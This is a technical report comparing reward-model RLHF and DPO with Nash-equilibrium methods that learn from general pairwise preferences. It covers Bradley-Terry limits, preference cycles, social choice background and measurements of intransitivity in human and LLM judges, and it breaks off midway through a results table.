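# Learning from General Pairwise Preferences in Language Model Alignment, Compared with Reward-Model RLHF

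## How do language models learn from comparisons between answers?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of adjusting a language model so that people prefer its answers. Pre-training teaches a model to continue text from the internet, which is a different skill from answering questions helpfully. Developers therefore show judges two or more answers to the same prompt, record which one each judge picks, and train the model on those choices. In the standard method, they train a second network to score answers, with higher scores for the sort of answer judges tend to pick, and then train the language model to produce answers that score higher. Since 2023, a smaller line of research has dropped the score and used the comparisons themselves to look for a model whose answers are preferred at least half the time against those of any other model. The clearest case for this approach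 is when preferences run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of scores can represent all three preferences.

A language model is given the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" and writes two responses. One explains in two sentences that air scatters blue light more than red, while the other takes a page to cover wavelengths, the human eye and sunsets. A judge reads both and picks the short one. The model learns from data that records only this choice, not how much better the short answer was. In early experiments, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

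In this report, x is a prompt and y is a response. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy, written π(y|x). Training begins from a fixed starting model, the reference policy μ, which developers have usually already fine-tuned on example answers. The preference function P(y ≻ y'|x) is the probability that a randomly drawn judge prefers y to y' for the prompt x. If 73 judges in 100 would pick the short answer about the sky, then P is 0.73 for short over long and 0.27 for long over short.

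That probability reflects both real disagreement between people and plain inconsistency, and judgments vary a lot. When Ziegler and colleagues tried their own labelling task, picking the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The probability also depends on which group of people the judge is drawn from, and in practice that group can be small.

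### Fitting a score and pushing it up

The best-known early example of the standard recipe is InstructGPT, OpenAI's reworking of GPT-3, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers themselves. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate such demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts, to produce a starting model. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for the same prompt, across about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking can be split into pairs, which gives a large dataset of records, each with a prompt x, a preferred response and a rejected one. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure aligns the model with a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not with human values at large.

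Next comes the score. The reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a single response and outputs one number, r(x, y). To connect this number with the judges' choices, developers assume that

P(y ≻ y'|x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic function σ to turn the gap between two responses' scores into the probability that the first is preferred. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Because only the gap matters, adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt does not change the probabilities. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929 to measure playing strength, and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952.

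Fitting the reward model is then ordinary classification. For each record, with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, the training loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

The loss is about 0.31 if the network scores the preferred response one point above the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores it one point below. Training lowers the average loss over all records. In the sky example, where 73 judges in 100 pick the short answer, the average loss is lowest when the short answer scores one point higher.

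The last step trains the language model itself, and the obvious target, the highest expected reward, is a bad one. The reward model has only seen responses of the kind the starting model writes, so its scores become unreliable as the policy moves away from them. Ziegler and colleagues, who rewarded positive sentiment in story continuations, noted that unconstrained training would lead to incoherent text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty and maximise

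E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ μ), with y drawn from π.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ μ) is the average of log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when π and μ are identical and grows as they separate. The weight τ sets the price of departure. (Papers differ on the symbol, and some write β for τ while others write β for 1/τ.)

This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = μ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x),

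where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. With this definition of π*, the objective for a given prompt equals τ log Z(x) − τ · KL(π ‖ π*). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and the divergence is never negative, so the best choice is the one that makes it zero, namely π = π*. In words, the ideal policy takes the starting model and multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

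The exponential makes the trained policy very sensitive to τ. In the sky example, the short answer scores one point higher than the long one. If the starting model is equally likely to write either, then at τ = 1 the trained policy favours the short answer by e to 1, or 73 to 27, the same split as among the judges. At τ = 0.1 the odds are e^10 to 1, about 22,000 to 1, so the policy almost never writes the long answer, although more than a quarter of the judges preferred it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that still presents this pipeline as the standard one, warn that a minor error in the scores can become a major one in the policy in this way.

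Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice because it sums over every possible response. Developers instead approach the optimum by trial and error, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, subtracts the penalty and shifts probability towards the responses that scored well after the penalty. InstructGPT's results established the method's reputation. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. They preferred the full-size version to GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

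Training on comparisons teaches a model to produce the kinds of answers judges pick, whatever their reasons for picking them. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers on 60,000 comparisons, and the resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. One explanation the researchers offered is that some labellers looked for copying as a quick check on accuracy.

There is a shortcut that removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula for the optimum around, so that it expresses the score through the policy: r(x, y) = τ log(π*(y|x)/μ(y|x)) + τ log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, and in that gap the unmanageable Z(x) cancels. What is left is a classification loss on the language model's own probabilities,

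−log σ(τ log(π(y_w|x)/μ(y_w|x)) − τ log(π(y_l|x)/μ(y_l|x))).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model by minimizing a loss, which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. It requires no sampling from the model during training and aims at the same optimum as reward-model RLHF. Both methods assume that judges' preferences reflect a score for each response, but DPO represents that score through the policy instead of a separate reward model.

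### Keeping the comparisons

A network can take the prompt and both responses as input and estimate P(y ≻ y'|x) directly, instead of deriving it from a difference of scores. Such a pairwise preference model can represent any pattern of preferences in the data, including cycles in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method for language models on this idea.

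With general pairwise preferences, there is no single score to maximise, because how well a response does depends on which response it is compared with. Munos and colleagues therefore compare whole policies. They define P(π ≻ π') as the probability that a judge prefers a response from π to one from π', averaged over responses and prompts. They seek a policy π* for which P(π* ≻ π') is at least one half for every π'.

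It is not obvious that such a policy exists, because preferences can form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Preferences are transitive if, whenever A wins against B at least half the time and B wins against C at least half the time, A also wins against C at least half the time. Bradley-Terry preferences are always transitive because each response has a single score, and if A scores at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, then A scores at least as high as C. When preferences over a finite set of responses are transitive and there are no exact ties, one response beats each of the others with probability above one half. This response is called the Condorcet winner, and a model that always gave it would be preferred to any rival at least half the time. Rock-paper-scissors has no Condorcet winner because every choice loses to another. Paper beats rock, scissors beat paper, and rock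 beats scissors.

Now treat it as a game between two players, with each paid the probability of winning and a tie counted as half a win. The row player's payoffs are these:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Scissors** | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Whatever one player receives, the other receives one minus that amount. The payoffs always add up to the same total, which makes this a constant-sum game. (Many papers rescale the payoffs to run from −1 to 1, so that they add up to zero, and speak of a zero-sum game.)

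In rock-paper-scissors, if a win scores 1, a tie 1/2 and a loss 0, a player who chooses each move a third of the time averages (1/2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1/2 against rock, and the same against paper and scissors. No opponent can push that player's average below 1/2. If the player instead chooses rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper averages 0.625. When both players choose all three moves equally often, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. A pair of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium.

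The same reasoning carries over to language models. Each player picks a policy, the policy produces a response, and the preference function supplies the payoff. The players' problem is

π* = arg max over π of (min over π' of P(π ≻ π')).

The Nash policy is the policy whose lowest win probability against any opponent is as high as possible. No policy can guarantee more than one half, since it gets exactly one half against a copy of itself. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some policy does guarantee one half, provided that players may randomise, which language models already do when they sample responses. If there is a Condorcet winner among the responses, the Nash policy puts all its probability on that response. Otherwise, it spreads its probability over several responses. Munos and colleagues also include the KL penalty in the game, which penalises both players for diverging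 from μ.

### Where the idea comes from

These ideas are much older than language models. A voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who lived in the 18th century, can be applied in this setting by ranking each response by its probability of beating another chosen at random. His contemporary the Marquis de Condorcet looked for a candidate who wins every head-to-head contest, and saw that majority preferences can form a cycle that leaves no such candidate. The two standards can disagree even without a cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, but B has the higher Borda score because it does so well against C. If the opponent is equally likely to be either of the other two, B scores 70% and A scores 55%.

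Social choice theorists, who study how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, later used chance to get around Condorcet's circle. They choose a lottery, which gives each candidate a probability of being picked, such that no other candidate or lottery beats it on average. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, credit work on these "maximal lotteries" to Kreweras (1965) and Fishburn (1984). A maximal lottery is the equilibrium strategy of the game just described, with candidates in place of responses.

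The idea reached machine learning through web search. A search engine can show a user a blend of two rankings and infer from the clicks which one the user preferred, but it gets no absolute grade for either. The abstract version of this problem is the dueling bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks two actions, sees which wins and tries to find the best. Most early algorithms assumed that a Condorcet winner existed. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) pointed out that there is often no such winner, and that a population's preferences can be intransitive even when every individual's are transitive. They allowed the learner to randomise and named the solution the von Neumann winner, because von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that it exists.

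RLHF developed separately over the same period. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) dates its modern form to 2011, when two groups independently proposed learning behaviour from qualitative preferences instead of numerical rewards. Christiano and colleagues applied the approach to deep networks in 2017, using simulated robots and Atari games, and Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models in 2019. Nearly all of this work began by fitting a reward to the preferences.

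The two lines of research met in 2023, when a theoretical paper by Wang and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions on the problem, a learner can find a von Neumann winner from human comparisons by adapting existing algorithms for games. Munos and colleagues, whose first version also dates from 2023, made this equilibrium a training target for language models and tested the approach on text summarisation. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) used the symmetry of the game. Because both players face the same problem, a single policy can train against itself. It produces several attempts, a preference model compares them in pairs, and each attempt's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Their experiments were on simulated control tasks, not language.

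## Which preferences can a single score not represent?

Ten responses to a prompt make 45 pairs, and a population of judges could in principle have any preference on each pair. A Bradley-Terry reward has to match all 45 probabilities with nine free parameters, since only the differences between the ten scores matter. In general, Fang and colleagues count n(n−1)/2 free probabilities for n responses and n − 1 free parameters in the model. Having fewer parameters makes the model useful because it lets a developer predict the outcome for pairs that nobody has compared, but it also prevents the model from representing most conceivable patterns of preference.

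Arguments about the limits of a single score usually focus on cyclic preferences. Preferences that form a consistent ranking can also fail to fit the Bradley-Terry model, and so can the pooled answers of judges who each fit it individually. These problems have different fixes, so it matters which one a developer has.

### Cycles

Munos and colleagues give an example with three judges and three responses. One judge ranks A over B over C, another ranks B over C over A, and the last ranks C over A over B. Nobody here is confused, since each judge has a complete and consistent ranking. Now draw a judge at random. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so

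P(A ≻ B) = P(B ≻ C) = P(C ≻ A) = 2/3.

No scores can represent a preference cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, because they would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Replacing the logistic function with another increasing function of the score gap doesn't help, because the scores would still have to satisfy the same inequalities.

Giving each judge a separate score fixes this example, but it would not help if a single judge's preferences were cyclic. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons. This could also happen with a single judge, for example one who picks the more accurate of two answers when accuracy clearly differs and the shorter one otherwise. A pairwise preference model can represent cycles that arise within one judge or across several.

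Cycles can also appear between policies when the single responses are in perfect order. Munos and colleagues show this with a version of the old puzzle of non-transitive dice. Suppose the responses are the numbers 1 to 9 and judges always prefer the larger number. Three policies each pick one of three numbers at random:

- Policy 1 picks from 2, 4 and 9.
- Policy 2 picks from 1, 6 and 8.
- Policy 3 picks from 3, 5 and 7.

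Policy 1 wins five of its nine equally likely pairings with policy 2, because its 9 beats all three of policy 2's numbers, while its 2 and its 4 each beat only the 1. The same method gives a probability of 5/9 that policy 2 beats policy 3, and also that policy 3 beats policy 1.

A score per response can reproduce these preferences almost exactly under the Bradley-Terry model, if the scores of neighbouring numbers are ten points apart. But no score per policy can predict which policy wins each comparison. The average number is 5 for all three policies, so they tie on average reward. This matters little if a developer can train any policy, because one that always answers 9 beats all three.

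It matters more when training cannot reach every policy. In another example from Munos and colleagues, Bradley-Terry holds exactly, with scores of 0 for A, log 9 (about 2.20) for B and log 2 (about 0.69) for C. Suppose the policy must write A exactly twice as often as B. Writing A two thirds of the time and B one third gives an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always writing C. Yet judges prefer C to that mixture with probability 50/99. So even when a score represents every preference correctly, maximizing its average can select a policy that loses the head-to-head comparison. The margin in this example is tiny, but a better reward model would not remove it. A strong KL penalty can act as a soft version of such a constraint.

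### Rankings that do not add up

Bradley-Terry demands much more than a consistent order. If p is the probability that one response beats another, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the model sets the logarithm of the odds equal to the score gap. Gaps add up, so log-odds must add up as well:

log-odds(A over C) = log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C).

Suppose judges prefer A to B with probability 0.60 and B to C with probability 0.60. The odds are 1.5 in each case. Under the Bradley-Terry model these odds multiply to 2.25, so the probability that judges prefer A to C must be 2.25/3.25, or 0.692. If the actual probability is 0.55 or 0.95, the ranking is still A over B over C, but the model cannot fit all three probabilities.

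Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) state in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry fits exactly when there is a positive function h such that the odds of y over y' equal h(y)/h(y') for every pair that occurs in the data. They also find that this is guaranteed if the winning response in each record comes from one distribution and the losing response comes independently from another. The score is then the logarithm of the response's probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second. A developer can arrange this by pairing answers from a good model with answers from a bad one and labelling the good model's answer the winner. Bradley-Terry then fits perfectly by construction, even though no judge has compared the answers, and the score measures which model probably wrote the text.

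A different curve could fit the 0.95 but not the 0.55. Halpern and colleagues write the general form as P(y ≻ y') = F(r(y) − r(y')), where the link function F is any increasing function with F(t) = 1 − F(−t). Because F is increasing, if A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.60 each, A must beat C with probability above 0.60, which rules out 0.55. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit the 0.95 if F(1) = 0.60 and F(2) = 0.95. But the same F applies to every other triple, so two steps of 0.60 would then always give 0.95. The normal curve of the Thurstone-Mosteller model, the best-known alternative to the logistic curve, does not fit the 0.95 because it turns two steps of 0.60 into 0.694.

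Models of this kind cannot represent a 0.55 probability that A beats C. Fang and colleagues point out that all such models imply strong stochastic transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then the probability that A beats C must be at least the larger of those two probabilities, which is 0.60 here. The table compares the examples by the sum of the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, which is zero whenever Bradley-Terry holds.

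| A over B | B over C | A over C | Sum of log-odds around the loop | Can a link function fit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.692 | 0 | Yes, the logistic |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 | −2.13 | Yes, another one |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.61 | No |
| 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.333 (the three judges) | 2.08 | No |

By this measure, the ranking with 0.95 is slightly further from Bradley-Terry than the cycle is. The absence of cycles is therefore weak evidence that a reward model fits.

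Preferences between texts could violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose B is a decent answer with a typo, A is the same answer with the typo corrected, and C is an answer in a quite different style. Suppose also that 95% of judges prefer A to B, and 55% prefer B to C. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds multiply, so 96% should prefer A to C. But people who like C's style are unlikely to change their minds over a typo, so the true figure might be 56%.

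A misfit of this kind can reverse a ranking. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) studies Elo ratings, the chess ratings that use the Bradley-Terry formula on another scale. It considers a case where player A narrowly beats both B and C, while B beats C easily. Using the win rates from the earlier Condorcet and Borda example, A wins 55% of its games against each opponent and B wins 95% against C. If every pair plays equally often, the best-fitting ratings put B above A and give B about a 61% chance of beating A, although A actually wins 55% of their games.

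Their repair is to give each player two numbers, a strength s and a consistency v, with

P(i beats j) = σ(v_i · v_j · (s_i − s_j)).

When all consistencies are positive, the stronger player is always the favourite, and the consistencies affect how heavily. The formula can produce the 0.55 that no link function could. Strengths of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 for A, B and C, with consistencies of 1, 4 and 1, give 0.60 for A over B, 0.60 for B over C and 0.55 for A over C. The formula is a special case of σ(u_i·v_j − v_i·u_j), where each player's u and v can be any two numbers. This general form can also represent cycles. Spacing the three responses from the three-judge example evenly around a circle of the right size, and using their coordinates as u and v, makes each response beat the next with probability 2/3.

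One pair of numbers per response is enough to represent the preferences among any three responses, as long as no preference is certain. For n responses, representing the preferences exactly can take up to n/2 pairs per response, rounded down. A thousand responses could therefore need a thousand numbers each, so scores with several dimensions are compact only if real preferences have a simpler structure than this worst case.

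Cycles apparently do occur in games. Bertrand and colleagues hid a fifth of the results in a range of games played by computer programs and predicted them from the rest. Using two numbers per player generally gave better predictions than Elo, which uses one. The gains were largest in games that experts consider cyclic, such as Blotto and Kuhn poker. In a few games whose results were pure noise, the extra numbers only led to overfitting. They also fitted human results from chess and StarCraft II. Once they kept only pairs of chess players with more than 80 games against each other, the fitted pattern was fully transitive. The StarCraft pattern appeared less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games. Whether judgments of text are more like chess or StarCraft in this respect has to be tested empirically.

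### Pooled judges

Suppose half the judges read carefully and half click at random. The careful judges fit Bradley-Terry exactly, preferring A to B with probability 0.90, B to C with probability 0.90, and A to C with probability 0.988. The random clickers also fit it, with equal scores for all three responses. When the two halves are pooled, the probabilities become 0.70 for A over B, 0.70 for B over C, and 0.744 for A over C. Under Bradley-Terry, the first two would imply 0.845 for A over C, so no single set of scores fits the pooled preferences.

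The general reason is that an average of logistic curves is not a logistic curve. In this example, the link function F(t) = 1/4 + σ(t)/2 fits the pooled votes exactly. It levels off at 0.75 because a quarter of all votes always go to the worse answer by accident. Changing the link function no longer works once groups want different things. If each judge in the three-judge example follows Bradley-Terry with five points between neighbours in the ranking, each answer beats the next one in the cycle with a pooled probability of 0.662. The population therefore has a cycle even though a score represents each judge's preferences. Pooling can thus cause both cycles and log-odds that do not match differences in a single score.

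*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao et al., 2025) proves a lower bound on the loss of any single Bradley-Terry reward when the population is a mixture of groups, each with its own reward. The bound rises as the groups' average preferences move apart. This is a fair argument against using one reward for everybody, but part of the bound comes from uncertainty about which group is judging, and a preference model that takes both responses as input would face that uncertainty too. With only two responses, a single score can match any pooled probability. If 60% of people prefer the short answer, a reward gap of 0.41 reproduces that percentage, even though nobody with a firm preference would choose the short answer 60% of the time.

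The solution in that case is to learn a separate score for each person, or at least for each group. Shen and colleagues train several reward heads on ordinary comparisons, along with a network that weights the heads according to the prompt. They then use a few extra examples to adjust the weights to a user's stated context. In their tests, this performed as well as fully supervised methods.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of judge, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. The three-judge example suggests why. A different population could consist of identical judges, each of whom picks A over B, B over C and C over A two times in three. If every judge is anonymous and compares only one pair, the two populations produce the same records. Representing the original judges takes three scores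 per response, but personal scores would not help represent the identical ones. Asking each judge to rank all three responses would help distinguish the two populations. A pairwise preference model avoids the problem by predicting only the pooled probability, so a developer cannot use it to find out which judges disagree with each other.

### What a richer description of the responses costs

A bigger reward model may still be unable to represent some preferences with a single score. A reward model usually turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the score from that list, so two responses with the same embedding get the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the model's excess loss, meaning its loss above the lowest that any predictor could reach, into two parts. Embedding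 loss comes from giving the same embedding to responses that judges treat differently. Agreement cost comes from preferences that the embedding preserves but no score can reproduce.

The example is again a cycle, in which each of three responses, A, B and C, is preferred to the next with probability 2/3. If the embedding cannot distinguish A from C, the preference probabilities average to 1/2 for every comparison. Equal scores fit these averages perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero and the whole excess loss, about 0.057 for each pair of different responses, is embedding loss. If the embedding distinguishes all three responses, the embedding loss is zero, but the best available scores are still equal. The excess loss is still about 0.057, and all of it is now agreement cost.

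Dong and colleagues prove that lower bounds on embedding loss and agreement cost move in opposite directions as embeddings gain detail. They measured both on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot answers. As embedding size grew, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size, and they conclude that richer representations can increase it.

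The shift between the two parts is convincing, but the intermediate optimum is less so. If a larger embedding only adds detail, the last layer can ignore the addition and compute any score it could from the smaller one, so the lowest attainable total cannot rise. Where the measured total did rise, either the fitting was probably imperfect or the larger embeddings did not simply add detail. In the DPO measurements, the researchers held the policy fixed instead of refitting it at each size.

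A richer embedding need not make a score worse, but it cannot enable a single score to represent a cycle of preferences. A function of two responses can use the same embedding and output the averaged probability for each pair directly. This avoids the loss from forcing all pairs to fit one score, leaving only the loss from details missing in the embedding, which a richer embedding can reduce.

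## How often are the preferences of people and AI judges cyclic?

The three-judge cycle proves that a population can have cyclic preferences, but not how often real populations do. Papers that propose training methods tend to rely on other work for the claim that cycles are common. For example, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that real preferences are often cyclic and cites earlier work, including a 1969 psychology experiment. If cycles are rare, or occur only among answers that judges can hardly tell apart, a developer loses little by ignoring them, although Bradley-Terry can still fail in other ways.

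### People choosing for themselves

For the 1969 experiment, published as *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Amos Tversky designed five gambles in which the prize falls as the chance of winning rises.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

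Tversky showed the chance of winning each gamble as the shaded part of a wheel and printed the prize as a number. Neighbouring gambles differed by one twenty-fourth in the chance of winning, which is hard to see on a wheel, and by 25 cents in the prize, which is easy to read. He expected people to go by the prize when they compared neighbouring gambles, and by the chance of winning when they compared A with E, where the difference on the wheel is easy to see. They would then prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, but E to A.

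Tversky gave eighteen Harvard undergraduates a preliminary session and kept the eight whose choices looked as if they might be intransitive. These eight judged every pair of gambles 20 times over multiple sessions, and several showed the predicted pattern. This is decent evidence that some people can be induced to make cyclic choices, but it doesn't show how common such choices are, because Tversky selected both the people and the gambles to look for cycles. The result suggests that cycles may also appear when people compare a series of answers, each slightly longer and slightly less accurate than the last, because such a series has the same structure as his gambles.

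Noise could explain some of what he saw. A person who is indifferent between two gambles has about a 25% chance of picking a given one at least 12 times out of 20. Occasional slips are less of a worry, because someone with a fixed ranking who occasionally presses the wrong button still picks the higher-ranked gamble more than half the time in the long run. Slips can therefore create a cycle only when there are too few trials.

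Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, raised a deeper objection. A person might have a perfectly consistent ranking at every moment and change it from one moment to the next. No single ranking can put A over B, B over C and C over A all at once, so each ranking satisfies at most two of the three. If every choice comes from some ranking, then

P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) + P(C ≻ A) ≤ 2.

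If a person's ranking changes from one choice to the next but is always transitive, the probabilities of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A can add up to at most 2. Changing rankings can therefore explain a cycle with three probabilities of 0.6, which add up to 1.8, but not one with three probabilities of 0.75, which add up to 2.25. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies, and found that much of the supposed evidence for intransitivity was consistent with transitive preferences that change in this way.

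That matters a great deal to a psychologist asking whether people are rational, but less to a developer, because a reward model is fitted to choices and not to the rankings behind them. Someone who switches evenly between the three judges' rankings produces the same cycle as the three judges do, and no score can represent it. The reanalysis weakens the claim that individuals hold cyclic preferences, but it doesn't settle how often their choice probabilities are cyclic.

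### Populations of judges

RLHF usually pools the preferences of many judges. Dong and colleagues credit Liu and colleagues (2025) with a proof that the probability of a Condorcet cycle, a cycle in majority preferences, approaches one exponentially fast as the number of annotators grows. As summarised, the result cannot hold for every population, because people who all agree never produce a cycle, however many are asked. It needs an assumption about how opinions vary, and it matters a lot which quantity grows.

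The simplest assumption is that each judge is equally likely to hold any possible ranking, independently of the others. Social choice theorists call this impartial culture. Three judges can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, of which 12, or 5.6%, produce a cycle. As more judges are added, the probability of a cycle rises toward a limit of about 8.8%.

Under impartial culture, a cycle becomes nearly certain as the number of responses grows. If n responses are divided into groups of three, the orders within different groups are independent, and each group has a probability of at least 1/18 of containing a cycle (for any odd number of judges from three up). The probability that no group contains one is therefore at most (17/18)^(n/3), rounding n/3 down, which falls exponentially with n. The probability of a cycle somewhere is at least about 85% with 100 responses and above 99% with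 300. A language model can write far more than 300 answers to a prompt, so this seems to be a serious problem for reward models.

There are good reasons to give little weight to cycles that arise under impartial culture, the assumption that every ranking is equally likely. Under this assumption, a randomly drawn judge prefers any response to any other with probability exactly one half, and equal scores represent those preferences perfectly. The cycles exist only in the particular panel of judges a developer hired, and the majorities behind them are small. With 1,000 judges, a typical majority differs from an even split by about 1.6 percentage points. Dong and colleagues avoid counting cycles of this sort by requiring each of the three probabilities in a cycle to exceed one half by at least a set margin. Under impartial culture, any fixed set of responses becomes less likely to contain a cycle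 that meets this requirement as the panel grows.

Even slight agreement among judges also makes majority cycles much less likely. Suppose 10% of judges share the ranking A over B over C, and the rest rank at random. A randomly chosen judge then has a 0.55 probability of preferring A to B, and the same probability of preferring B to C and A to C. In a panel of 1,000, the chance of a majority cycle among these three responses falls from almost 9%, when every judge ranks at random, to less than 0.2%.

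Other patterns of opinion rule out cycles. Suppose answers differ only in length, and each judge has an ideal length and likes an answer less the further it is from that ideal. If the judges are ordered by ideal length, an answer that exactly suits the middle judge beats any longer answer, because the middle judge and everyone who wants something shorter form a majority. It beats any shorter answer for the same reason. The economist Duncan Black described this case in 1948, and no distribution of ideal lengths can produce a cycle in it. Cycles become possible again once judges care about two things, such as length and technical level.

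Real judges fall somewhere between these extremes. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another far more often than judges with independent random rankings would, so impartial culture clearly exaggerates disagreement in their task. Only measurement can show how much the remaining disagreement resembles a single line or several competing standards.

### How chance produces false cycles

Most preference datasets cannot be used to measure how often preferences are cyclic. A cycle involves three comparisons among the same three responses, so a dataset with one comparison per prompt contains no cycles, even if its judges' preferences are cyclic. Halpern and colleagues note that feedback covers only a sparse set of comparisons, made by a small subset of evaluators, and that a model has to generalise from these to everything else.

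Collecting several responses per prompt does not always make cycles detectable. OpenAI's contractors ranked the outputs used for InstructGPT, and one person's ranking cannot express a cycle, so the pairs taken from it cannot contain one. The same is true of pairs derived from one person's numerical ratings. Pooling several people's rankings can still reveal a cycle in the population's preferences, but not in any individual's.

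When judges compare all three pairs separately, some cycles arise by chance. Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so random choices produce a cycle 25% of the time. If judges are equally likely to prefer either response in each pair, taking a majority of several independent votes per pair does not lower this rate, because each majority is also random.

If the true preferences are merely close, more votes help slowly. Suppose Bradley-Terry holds and judges prefer A to B with probability 0.55, B to C with probability 0.55, and therefore A to C with probability 0.60. There is no cycle in the population, but these are the chances of finding one in the majority votes:

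| Independent judgments per pair | Chance of a false cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 101 | 4% |
| 401 | 0.05% |

When there is only one judgment per pair, counting cyclic triples is a poor way to detect a true cycle. In the three-judge example, where each probability is 2/3, drawing a new judge for every comparison gives a cyclic triple one time in three, compared with one time in four for coin-flipping.

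The direction of the cycles is more informative. Under Bradley-Terry, the outcome "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" is exactly as likely as its reverse, because the score gaps around the loop cancel. In the three-judge example, the first has probability 8/27 and the reverse 1/27. A developer who repeats the three comparisons many times should see an even split if a score lies behind the choices, and eight to one if the cycle is real. (A lopsided split refutes Bradley-Terry, but it does not by itself establish a cycle, because some consistent rankings also violate Bradley-Terry.)

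Establishing a cycle in a particular triple requires all three majorities to be significantly above one half. An 80% chance of detecting the three-judge cycle, with the usual 5% test for each pair, takes roughly 80 judgments per pair, or nearly 1,000 if the true probabilities are 0.55. Few developers will pay for that many human judgments on a single prompt. For a large collection of comparisons, the practical alternative is to check whether a model that allows cycles predicts held-out results better than one that doesn't, as Bertrand and colleagues did for games.

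### AI judges

Asking a language model to compare answers is cheap, so researchers can have it judge every pair in a set several times. The most detailed measurements come from *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Each judge compared every pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave.

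They began with four groups of three models, chosen by how far apart the models were on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. For each group, they counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences among the three answers were not transitive. They did this count twice, once treating any probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie and once without that rule.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
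|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (far apart) | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
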